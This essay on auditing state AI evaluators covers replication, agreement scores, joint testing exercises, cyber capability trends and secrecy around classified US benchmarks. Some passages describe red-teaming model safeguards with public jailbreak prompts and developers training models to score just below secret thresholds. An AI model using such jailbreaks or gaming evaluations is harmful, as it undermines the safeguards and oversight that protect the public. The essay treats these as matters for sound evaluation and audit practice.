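Open weights let a laboratory keep the exact same model indefinitely. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented processors, and anyone with similar hardware could run the same model in five years. Developers of closed models withdraw old versions and change current ones, sometimes without changing the name. The Mythos Preview that completed AISI's "Cooling Tower" network was a newer version than the one AISI had first tested. Two laboratories that tested "Mythos Preview" a few weeks apart could have got different results without either making a mistake. An evaluator should therefore record the exact version, and its access agreement should require the developer to keep that version available for repeat tests.

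AISI's open-source software, Inspect, makes a test much easier to rerun. It supplies standard parts for tasks, tools, agents and scoring, so a second laboratory can load a test instead of rebuilding it, and it logs each run. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent on DeepSeek, and the 2025 exercise used Inspect with CAISI's version of Cybench. But access to Inspect doesn't give a laboratory access to all of AISI's tests, because AISI keeps many of its tasks and transcripts private. An opinion piece from CEPA, a Washington think tank, therefore overstates AISI's openness when it claims that AISI publishes its methods and findings on Inspect.

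Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* recommends common infrastructure because it makes joint tests more efficient. It does, but occasionally running a test on different software is an easy precaution against a flaw in the shared tool. In 2024, government evaluators tested one model on both Inspect and Moonshot, another open-source toolkit.

Held-out tasks are harder to share because they are no longer held out once published. An evaluator can lend them to another laboratory in confidence or run them on a model that an outsider submits. If the tasks are classified, only reviewers with security clearance can repeat the test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes a Canadian proposal that evaluators be as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, and withhold only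 sensitive details such as weapons-related datasets and ways around safeguards.

Computing costs rarely prevent a laboratory from repeating a benchmark. Ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, use at most 1 billion tokens, which would cost less than $3,500 at the highest rate DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro. Repeating the biology trial with novices would cost about $1.9 million, so laboratories are much less likely to retest uplift findings than benchmark scores.

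A second laboratory also needs the original transcripts. Without them, it can discover that its result differs but will struggle to find out why.

### Accreditation, proficiency tests and the E score

Laboratories that measure lead in drinking water or the strength of steel have routine ways of checking one another. The first is accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to examine a laboratory's staff, methods, equipment and records. They also check that the laboratory protects its impartiality and estimates the uncertainty of its results. Accreditation covers only the tests named in its scope, so a state evaluator accredited for a cyber benchmark could not claim accreditation for a biology trial. The US state evaluator is part of NIST, which runs one of the American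 accreditation programs, so the evaluator would do better to choose a different program.

An accredited laboratory can still get a wrong answer, so laboratories also take *proficiency tests*. An organizer sends each laboratory the same material, such as water containing a known amount of lead, and compares its result with the known value. ISO/IEC 17043 sets the rules for organizers. The known-answer study proposed earlier, in which evaluators test models whose abilities someone else already knows, would be a proficiency test for government evaluators.

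A common way to score such a test is

E = (x − X) / √(U² + V²),

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and U and V are their uncertainties, normally stated as 95 percent margins. An absolute value above 1 signals disagreement. Two AI evaluators can use the same formula to compare their results, but a high score won't tell them which one is wrong. A low score is not always reassuring either, because a laboratory that claims an enormous uncertainty will agree with everyone.

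To use the formula, an auditor needs two results for the same test with their uncertainties. One pair comes from a pilot in November 2024, when the American and British institutes ran the open model Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives 96.4 ± 0.5 percent for the American test and 94.8 ± 0.6 percent for the British one. If those are 95 percent margins,

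E = (96.4 − 94.8) / √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 1.6 / 0.78 = 2.0,

which is a clear disagreement. But the network did not define "±". GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and the standard error of a 96.4 percent score on that many questions is 0.5 points. The published figures are therefore almost certainly standard errors, and an auditor has to double them to get 95 percent margins. That halves E to 1.02, a borderline result.

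Even 1.02 is probably too low. The formula assumes that the two errors are independent, but both institutes used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain the gap between them.

Singapore's institute also took part and scored 96.2 percent, but it stated no uncertainty, so nobody can calculate E from its published result alone. For a simple percentage, an outsider can estimate the uncertainty from the number of questions. That doesn't work if the evaluator left out the number of questions or used a statistical model to fill in missing scores, as CAISI did for DeepSeek's hacking score.

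### The joint testing exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. According to the UK government, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as its coordinator.

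In some joint tests, the laboratories do not repeat each other's work. When the American and British institutes examined OpenAI's o1 together in December 2024, they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to US AISI. The network's exercises are more useful for checking whether results repeat, because several members worked on the same tasks.

The 2024 pilot is a good example of how to track down a disagreement. Singapore's first score on GSM8K was 89.9 percent, more than six points below the American one, although both teams had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The institutes exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the model's answers and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent after they aligned both.

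On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving its prompt. E for the American and British scores is 9.4 even with doubled margins, yet neither team made a mistake. Their margins, like CAISI's, left out the effect of the prompt.

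The second exercise, in early 2025, tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran the tests and how Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Chinese ones on their own systems. An AI model graded the answers, and then people did. The human and AI grades differed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 10.6 percent of the Chinese ones, so two laboratories with different graders could get quite different scores from identical answers. The Japanese team noted that its annotators could see the AI's grade before giving their own, which may have made them agree with it more often. The organizers kept the AI's grades separate in the next exercise.

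For the cyber part of the third exercise, later in 2025, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and Intercode. They agreed on a common baseline, then each team varied different settings, including temperature, token budget, prompts and tools. The results depended far more on the benchmark than on any of these settings. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68 percent of Intercode tasks but 11 percent of Cybench tasks. Faults in the test machines also affected the results. A keyword search found signs of them in 40 percent of Model F's failures on Intercode and 13 percent of Model E's. All 20 attempts at one task failed, and in the run the researchers examined, the machine could not download a file that anyone could open in a web browser.

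Seah and colleagues also found that doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. By 2026, however, AISI was giving models up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and found that they would probably still improve with more.

Institutes in Singapore and South Korea have since run a better test of whether two laboratories reach the same answer. Each put three anonymous models through the same 11 office tasks, such as processing a refund or preparing for a new employee's arrival, with ten runs per task. They checked whether the model did the job correctly and whether it mishandled confidential data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institutes agreed on the main features of the scaffold and the scoring but built separate test environments to see whether this would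 change the findings. The table shows the initial results, from January 2026.

| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, South Korea | Safe and correct, Singapore | Safe and correct, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

The institutes did not publish margins of error, but their counts allow a rough calculation. Model A was fully safe in 62 of 109 runs in Singapore and 38 of 110 in South Korea. If the runs were independent, each percentage has a margin of error of about 9 points, and E is 1.7. However, ten runs of the same task are not independent. If their results have a correlation of a little over 0.2, E falls to 1. The institutes could settle this by publishing the counts for each task.

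Both laboratories ranked the three models in the same order. This gives the ranking some support, although two random rankings of three models would match one time in six. An auditor could therefore accept that Model A is safer than Model C, but not that Model A is safe 57 percent of the time.

Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in setup and scaffolding. Both institutes used another AI model to play the user. In South Korea's version, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question, while in Singapore's the two took turns. Model C ran out of steps in 41 runs in South Korea and 13 in Singapore.

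The similarity between Model C's safety results in the two countries is misleading. The model passed 64 percent of the applicable checks in Singapore and 60 percent in South Korea, but the Korean figure is based on only 47 checks, compared with 293 in Singapore. In South Korea, 82 percent of the checks did not apply because the model failed before it reached any data it could leak.

None of these exercises was a proficiency test, because the institutes compared notes as they worked and Singapore could replace its first GSM8K score. In a proficiency test, the first answer counts. The institutes also withheld the models' names in the third exercise and in the test by Singapore and South Korea, so outsiders can't rerun either one, even where the weights are public. In the second exercise, they named the two models but didn't say which results came from which. The United States is not listed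 as a participant in either of the 2025 exercises, although CAISI (2026) reports that it hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025.

The network had just completed its first guidance on best practice when it met in Seoul in July 2026, and it plans further guidance on testing agents. A natural next step would be a blind round, in which each member tests the same named open model on the same tasks and submits its result, with a margin of error, before seeing the other members' results.

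### How fast cyber ability is growing

In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months. Doubling every 4.7 months multiplies the length by 5.9 in a year, compared with 2.8 at the earlier rate.

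AISI runs each model on a set of self-contained hacking tasks, measuring a task's length by the time a human expert would need. It then works out the model's *time horizon*, the task length beyond which the model's success rate drops below 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models over time.

The human times are the weakest part of the estimate. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If every time were twice as long as it should be, correcting them would halve all the horizons and leave the doubling time unchanged. But an error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. If the times were right for 15-minute tasks but twice as long as they should be for eight-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between, the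 true doubling time would be 5.9 months. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for them.

UK AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old models with new ones. The limit understates what models can do, and it probably understates recent progress too, since newer models gain more from a larger budget. But without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out after AISI made the 4.7-month estimate and did much better than the trend predicted, but the tasks are too short to measure by how much.

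AISI also checked whether the trend depends on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range doesn't account for mistakes in the human times or the choice of tasks, so it is not a margin of error.

Two other groups have tested the claim with different tasks. METR measures time horizons in software engineering, and AISI calculated from METR's results that they had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, studied hacking with the help of ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. These figures mean growth of about 7 times and 4 times a year. We cannot tell whether they agree with AISI's, in the sense of the E score, without a margin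 of error for each.

Their rough agreement does make it unlikely that AISI's trend comes from a fault in its own tasks or timings. But the three estimates have a lot in common:

- **The method.** Lyptus based its study on METR's method, and AISI measures the same quantity. If human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model, all three are wrong in similar ways.
- **The starting point.** All three trends begin in 2024, and AISI chose where to start METR's. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months when it started from 2019.
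- **The models.** All three follow the leading models of the same few years, so they describe the same burst of progress. They are not three separate pieces of evidence that it will continue.
- **The type of task.** Developers can train models on self-contained tasks with a clear right answer. If models improve faster on these than on messier work, all three estimates will exaggerate progress in real attacks.

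AISI acknowledges that its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems, and more studies of the same kind wouldn't either. A more informative replication would use networks with active defenders, which AISI is now developing.

AISI could also let outsiders recompute the trend without revealing any tasks. For each task, it would publish how long it takes a human, whether that time was measured or estimated, and how often each model succeeded. An analyst could then exclude the tasks with estimated times and see whether the doubling time is still close to 4.7 months.

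## Auditing results that are classified or withheld

AISI could publish figures for each task in its cyber trend without helping anyone attack a network. The tasks and transcripts behind those figures are harder to release, because readers can learn an attack from a transcript of a model carrying it out, and published tasks can contaminate the training data of later models. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI said it would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It also planned to publish only some of its results, leaving out sensitive and proprietary information.

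Secrecy also hides mistakes. Critics could question CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek only because CAISI had published the scores behind it. If CAISI had classified the scores and announced only "about eight months", outsiders would not have known about the extrapolated hacking result or how much weight the three disputed benchmarks carried.

### How strong the case for secrecy is

The case for secrecy depends on what the evaluator is withholding.

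| What the evaluator withholds | Case for secrecy | What it could publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Strong for weapons recipes, working attacks and held-out questions | The number and type of tasks, with a harmless example |
| Transcripts | Strong for successful attacks, weaker for other runs | Counts of how the runs ended, with edited extracts |
| Thresholds | Mixed | The reasoning behind the threshold and the date it was set |
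| Scores | Usually weak | The scores, with margins of error |
| The existence of a finding | Weak, except while someone is fixing the problem | A dated notice that a finding exists |

An evaluator can keep its tasks secret and still publish enough for readers to check some of its conclusions, as CAISI's July 2026 report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 shows. CAISI tested the model's safeguards with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safeguards), using the most effective of 30 public ones for each model. It kept the requests private but published their number and the activities they covered. Knowing the number, a reader can calculate that a model that refused all 30 might still comply with almost 10 percent of similar requests. CAISI didn't state the number of requests in its biology safeguards test, although publishing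 it wouldn't have helped an attacker.

Scores rarely show anyone how to do harm. An attacker may use them to choose a model, but developers already advertise their models' abilities. In July, a month after the White House had moved to restrict such reports, the government still published some cyber scores. CAISI's report gave the results of three American models on the hacking test ExploitBench: 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8.

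A threshold is the score at which a government starts to treat a model as dangerous. There is good reason to keep it secret, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But developers are the outsiders most likely to learn the threshold, since they need to know whether their models are covered. If they know it and the public doesn't, developers can still game the evaluation, and the public can't check whether the government treats similar models alike.

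An evaluator will find it hardest to justify keeping the existence of a finding secret for long. If it discovers a way around the safeguards of a widely used model, it should give the developer time to fix the problem before announcing anything. After that, silence mainly prevents outsiders from asking questions. It also makes published findings harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell how many others the evaluator left out.

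### The American dispute of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, must consult other officials before deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST, which houses CAISSI, has only a consulting role in setting up the process.

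Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model", and that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, so the secrecy predates the order.

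The security argument for classifying the benchmark is that adversaries could otherwise work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) sets out this argument but objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. The White House presented the order as a way to secure critical infrastructure and the government's own networks. According to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*, the White House denied that it was overseeing all new models and said that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

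A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside government.

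Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) agreed that the government had to protect critical systems and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the government to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He cited competition with China, noting that CAISI's reports had shown how far Chinese models lagged and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

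Some work still came out during the pause. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report in July and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British two weeks later. NIST later posted an item on GLM-5.3, released on 14 August. All three concern Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report names the American models it used for comparison, but the joint assessment doesn't. An auditor should ask who decided to leave out the names, since it could have been the White House, the British or the developers.

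The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July on its cover but gives the developer's market value as of 17 July. Either someone revised the report after 8 July, or one of the dates is wrong. An auditor could ask for earlier drafts and compare them with the published version.

In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking CAISI's reports. He also asked about studies of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points (Khanna, 2026). Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to conduct these studies and publish the results "as appropriate", but press reports said it had stopped doing so. The GLM-5.2 report has sections on general ability, cyber ability, security and safeguards, but none on propaganda or censorship.

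CAISSI still publishes on methods. In November it released draft guidance on measuring uplift, which was opened for public comment through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). So outsiders can comment on how the center should measure uplift in general, even when they can't see how it tested a particular model.

### The framework and the lawsuit

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which is supposed to set the terms for developers to share their models. A White House official said that being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

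Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group seeks the framework's text, the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the program. The complaint also describes a 12 June Commerce Department directive that led to the worldwide suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. The department lifted its restrictions 18 days later. An auditor would want to know which test results, if any, each decision was based on.

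Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first response to the request contained 132 pages, nearly all redacted. More than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to release the framework, according to Semafor. The signatories of their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the R Street Institute, which favors free markets.

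On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the records: the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of the executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners. The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security, that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protected some of the records, and that the messages drew on companies' confidential customer lists. It withheld the draft order to protect internal deliberations and legal advice.

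The customer lists are a plausible reason to black out names. The national security claim is harder to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. The exemption covers only information the government has properly classified, and the official had treated the framework as unclassified. Perhaps the official was wrong, or someone classified all or part of the framework afterwards. An auditor should ask who classified it, when, and whether the whole document needed protection.

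Even if Protect Democracy wins everything it asked for, outsiders won't be able to judge the tests, because its complaint expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The framework could show who decides and on what terms, but not whether the NSA's benchmark measures the danger it is meant to.

### The Patriot missile in 1991

The dispute over the Patriot missile shows what outsiders can learn when an agency controls the best data. During the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and Patriots were fired to intercept them. In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot's manufacturer that it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds engaged. After the war, the Army claimed success rates of about 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel. By April 1992, it had lowered them to about 70 and 40 percent.

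Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did not have the Army's radar data, so he used television footage. He and his colleague George Lewis studied it frame by frame, comparing the paths of the missiles with the Patriots' explosions and checking whether Scud warheads exploded on the ground. Postol told Congress that the Patriot's success rate could be well below 10 percent, possibly zero.

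Defenders of the Patriot objected that news cameras were too slow to show whether an interceptor had hit its target. The cameras recorded about 30 frames a second, and two missiles approaching each other at a combined speed of 3 kilometers a second cover 100 meters between frames, far more than the distance between a hit and a miss. Postol and Lewis replied that many of the misses were large enough to see anyway. The Defense Department also claimed that an article by Postol contained classified information, although he had written it from public sources.

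The General Accounting Office, the congressional audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office, could examine the Army's records, and in September 1992 it reported on the evidence for each claimed success. By then the Army had high confidence that Patriots had destroyed a warhead in about 25 percent of engagements. The auditors found the strongest kind of evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud or radar signs of debris, for only about 9 percent of engagements. For the remaining 16 percent, they could not tell from the records whether the Patriot had come close enough to destroy the warhead.

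The 9 percent is the share of engagements with a well-supported success, about four out of somewhat over 40. It is not an estimate of how often the Patriot worked, because the missile may have destroyed other warheads and the Army had not collected the data to prove it. The auditors therefore could not confirm Postol's estimate, but they showed that the Army's evidence fell far short of its claims.

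An auditor with access can grade a cyber test in the same way. Of Model K's 24 successes, perhaps 15 have complete transcripts showing that the model broke in by itself, six have only an automatic score, and three are cases where the model may have found a published solution. The evaluator can then state that it has strong evidence of success on 15 of the 40 networks, even if it cannot release any transcripts.

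### The Pentagon's testing office

The Patriot audit was a one-off inquiry, but the Pentagon has a permanent office that reviews the testing of major weapons and is separate from the teams that develop and buy them. Its head is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983 amid complaints that the armed services judged their own weapons too generously. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The law gives the director access to the department's test records and requires the director to report to Congress. A major weapon normally can't enter full production until the director has reported on whether its testing was adequate and whether it works in realistic combat conditions.

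The director can read classified results and tell Congress when they are poor, even if the officials buying the weapon disagree. Executive Order 14409 contains no equivalent. The NSA's director makes the decision about a model, and nobody outside the responsible agencies has to report on whether the testing was good enough.

The office's history also shows that such a check can weaken without a change in the law. The office put some details from its fiscal year 2021 report into a restricted edition that was closed to the public. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. Federal News Network reported that the office's public reports went offline in July 2026. The director must still report to Congress by law, but academics and journalists can no longer easily compare a new claim about a weapon with earlier test results. Anyone auditing a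 state evaluator should save dated copies of its reports.

### Checking a result without publishing it

The most direct way for an evaluator to give outsiders some assurance about a secret result is to let *cleared reviewers*, outside experts with security clearances, read the files. The reviewers should choose which runs to inspect, rescore them, and compare the classified conclusion with its evidence. They should then publish an unclassified statement of what they examined, what they couldn't see, and whether they agree with the conclusion. A body other than the evaluator should appoint them, since an agency that chooses its own reviewers can avoid likely critics.

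Reviewers with access to classified material can answer their assigned question correctly and still miss a serious fault outside it. In 1993 the US government had five outside cryptographers review SKIPJACK, a secret cipher that the NSA had designed for a telephone encryption chip. They reported no significant risk that anyone could break it through a shortcut. After the NSA declassified the cipher in 1998, academics found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling but not on the full cipher, so the reviewers' conclusion held up. But their report covered only the cipher. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, experimented with a device that used SKIPJACK and found a way to defeat the feature meant to let the government decrypt calls. His method exploited the feature's 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values.

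A *separate research center* could do this work permanently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers to assess the evaluations. These centers are nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. The proposal names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

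These centers would be independent of the developers but less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, the centers' customer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built ExploitBench, so that university's institute should not judge it. An assessor's own work also has to be open to review by someone else, as a dispute involving Lincoln Laboratory shows. In 1998 some of the laboratory's staff belonged to a government team that endorsed a contractor's analysis of a missile-defense sensor test. Postol accused the team of hiding flaws, and MIT could not investigate for years because the Pentagon withheld classified data. A later inquiry with access to the data cleared the laboratory's staff.

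*Public summaries* reach more people. A good one gives the conclusion, the date, the kind of evidence and the evaluator's confidence as a number. Under the US intelligence agencies' standard, "likely" and "probably" mean a 55 to 80 percent chance. CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, but gave no percentage next to the word. With numbers, readers can compare the evaluator's confidence with how often it is right. If an evaluator makes 20 statements with 90 percent confidence and only 14 turn out to be true, it is almost certainly overconfident. If the outcomes stay classified too, only a cleared reviewer can make this comparison.

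A public summary can also omit caveats that appear in the full report. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version of the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs had left out many of the doubts and dissents in the classified text. Someone who has read both versions should confirm in writing that the public one expresses no more certainty than the original.

*Delayed release* suits secrets that become less dangerous over time. When an evaluator classifies a result, it can also set a date or an event for publishing it, such as six months after the developer fixes a flaw. This works for many cyber findings, but a recipe for a biological weapon would be just as dangerous in ten years. Delay also makes a result less useful. Congress's auditors published their Patriot report about 19 months after the war. At the pace AISI measured in May 2026, the cyber tasks that models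 can complete would become about 16 times longer in that time. A release that late could still show whether the evaluator had been careful, but it would come too late to correct a decision about the model.

*Harmless stand-in tasks* let outsiders repeat an approximation of the secret test. The evaluator builds public tasks that require similar skills, runs the same models on both sets, and reports how closely the scores agree. A laboratory that gets the same results on the public set has checked the evaluator's software and effort, but not the secret tasks. Estimating the correlation between the two sets precisely also requires many models. With ten models and a measured correlation of 0.9, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.98. A high correlation may reflect only the models' general ability, and contamination may later raise the public scores but not the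 secret ones.

A *cryptographic fingerprint* can prove that nobody has changed a result since a certain date. Suppose an evaluator wants to keep Model K's score secret for a year:

1. It writes the full result in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It computes a hash of the file, the short code described earlier, and publishes it with the date.
3. A year later it releases the file, and anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the published one.

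The random number is necessary because the score can take only 41 values, from 0 to 40. Without it, an outsider who could predict the rest of the file could hash all 41 versions and see which one matched. A dishonest evaluator could also publish 41 hashes, one for each possible score, and later open only the one it liked. To prevent this, the evaluator should announce how many tests it is running and publish exactly one numbered hash for each. A hash doesn't prove that the original result was correct. It also can't force the evaluator to open the file if the result becomes embarrassing, so a court, a legislature or an independent body needs a copy of the file and the power to release it.

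### What each level of access supports

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, offers a way to describe how much an audit can prove. It defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. A level 1 audit is limited in time and access, and relies heavily on what the company provides. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Applied to a state evaluator and its finding about Model K, the levels might look like this:

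| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short visit, the written methods and transcripts chosen by the evaluator | The finding is consistent with the files provided |
| 2 | Several months, interviews with staff and a free choice of transcripts | The evaluator followed its stated method, and serious mistakes are unlikely |
| 3 | All the records, the tasks, and the model itself for new tests | The finding holds up when someone else repeats the test, and large omissions are unlikely |
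| 4 | Permanent access, with independent logs of every run | Even deliberate concealment would probably come to light |

A security clearance does not by itself raise the level. A cleared reviewer who spends two days with a folder the evaluator prepared is still at level 1. University researchers without clearances could get closer to level 3 for CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, because the weights and several of the benchmarks are public, though they would still have to take the private tests on trust.

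Levels 3 and 4 would be expensive, and level 4 depends partly on technology that does not exist yet. An evaluator with CAISSI's budget could not offer them for every result. It could reserve level 3 for findings that might lead the government to restrict a model, and use level 1 or 2 for routine comparisons.

The public does not have even level 1 access to the NSA's classified benchmark, because the agencies have released no methods, scores or thresholds. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence about a company's accounts issue a "disclaimer of opinion", which states that they can't judge whether the accounts are right. An outsider asked to assess the benchmark should likewise say that they can't judge it.

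## How political pressure reaches a finding and what traces it leaves

Officials rarely need to change a number to influence a finding. They can delay the report until after an election, or replace the director and leave the staff to infer why. A cleared reviewer who read every transcript could therefore confirm that Model K took control of 24 of the 40 networks and still miss the political pressure. Delays and replacements leave traces, but they also happen for ordinary reasons, so an auditor who finds a trace has to rule out those reasons before calling it pressure.

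| Where pressure can enter | A trace outsiders can look for | An innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | A director leaves soon after an unwelcome finding, or just before one is due | A new government is replacing officials, or the director did the job badly |
| Budget | Money for one line of testing falls while the rest holds steady | The tests had become too easy to be informative |
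| Choice of models | Reports cover foreign models but not domestic ones | Anyone can test open-weight models, while agreements with domestic developers may forbid publication |
| Choice of comparison | The rival model or baseline changes between drafts | The developer withdrew the old rival, or a test run failed |
| Wording | The summary is more certain, or less, than the team's own draft | An editor corrected an overstatement |
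| Timing | The release date moves to suit a vote, a summit or a product launch | A developer needed time to fix a flaw |
| Suppression | Tests that appear in plans or contracts never lead to a report | The test broke, or the result would help an attacker |

How strongly a trace suggests pressure depends on how often it also appears without pressure. Suppose an auditor initially sees a 10 percent chance that officials applied pressure over the Model K finding, and then learns that the report came out two months late. If 60 percent of findings under pressure come out late, and 30 percent of all others do too, the delay doubles the odds of pressure from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability only to 18 percent. Suppose the auditor then learns that a minister's office had asked for the draft, which happens with half of the findings under pressure and a tenth of the others. The odds rise fivefold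 to 10:9, a probability of 53 percent.

That multiplication is valid only if the two traces are independent, and they are not. A minister's office that asks for a draft delays the report just by reading it, so the true figure is lower than 53 percent. The percentages are invented, but an auditor can measure some of them for a real evaluator, such as how often its routine reports run late.

Changes in wording are easier to establish if the auditor can get the drafts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the air in Lower Manhattan was safe to breathe. In 2003 the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that a White House office had persuaded the agency to add reassuring statements to its early press releases and delete cautionary ones. The inspector general also found that the agency had not had enough data to give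 such a sweeping assurance. The White House had a legitimate reason to coordinate what agencies told the public in an emergency, but that doesn't explain why the agency went beyond its data.

### AD-X2, the battery additive

NIST, CAISI's parent, was called the National Bureau of Standards in 1953, when its director nearly lost his job in a dispute over a car battery additive. The additive, AD-X2, was a powder, mostly sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate, that Jess Ritchie's company in Oakland, California, sold as a way to revive worn-out batteries. The Bureau had been testing similar products since the 1920s and had concluded that they didn't work. It reached the same conclusion about AD-X2.

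Ritchie objected that laboratory tests missed what drivers saw on the road, and produced testimonials from satisfied customers. His objection raised a fair question about criterion validity, but testimonials can't answer it. A weak battery may recover after a careful recharge with nothing added, so only a comparison with untreated batteries can show whether the powder helped.

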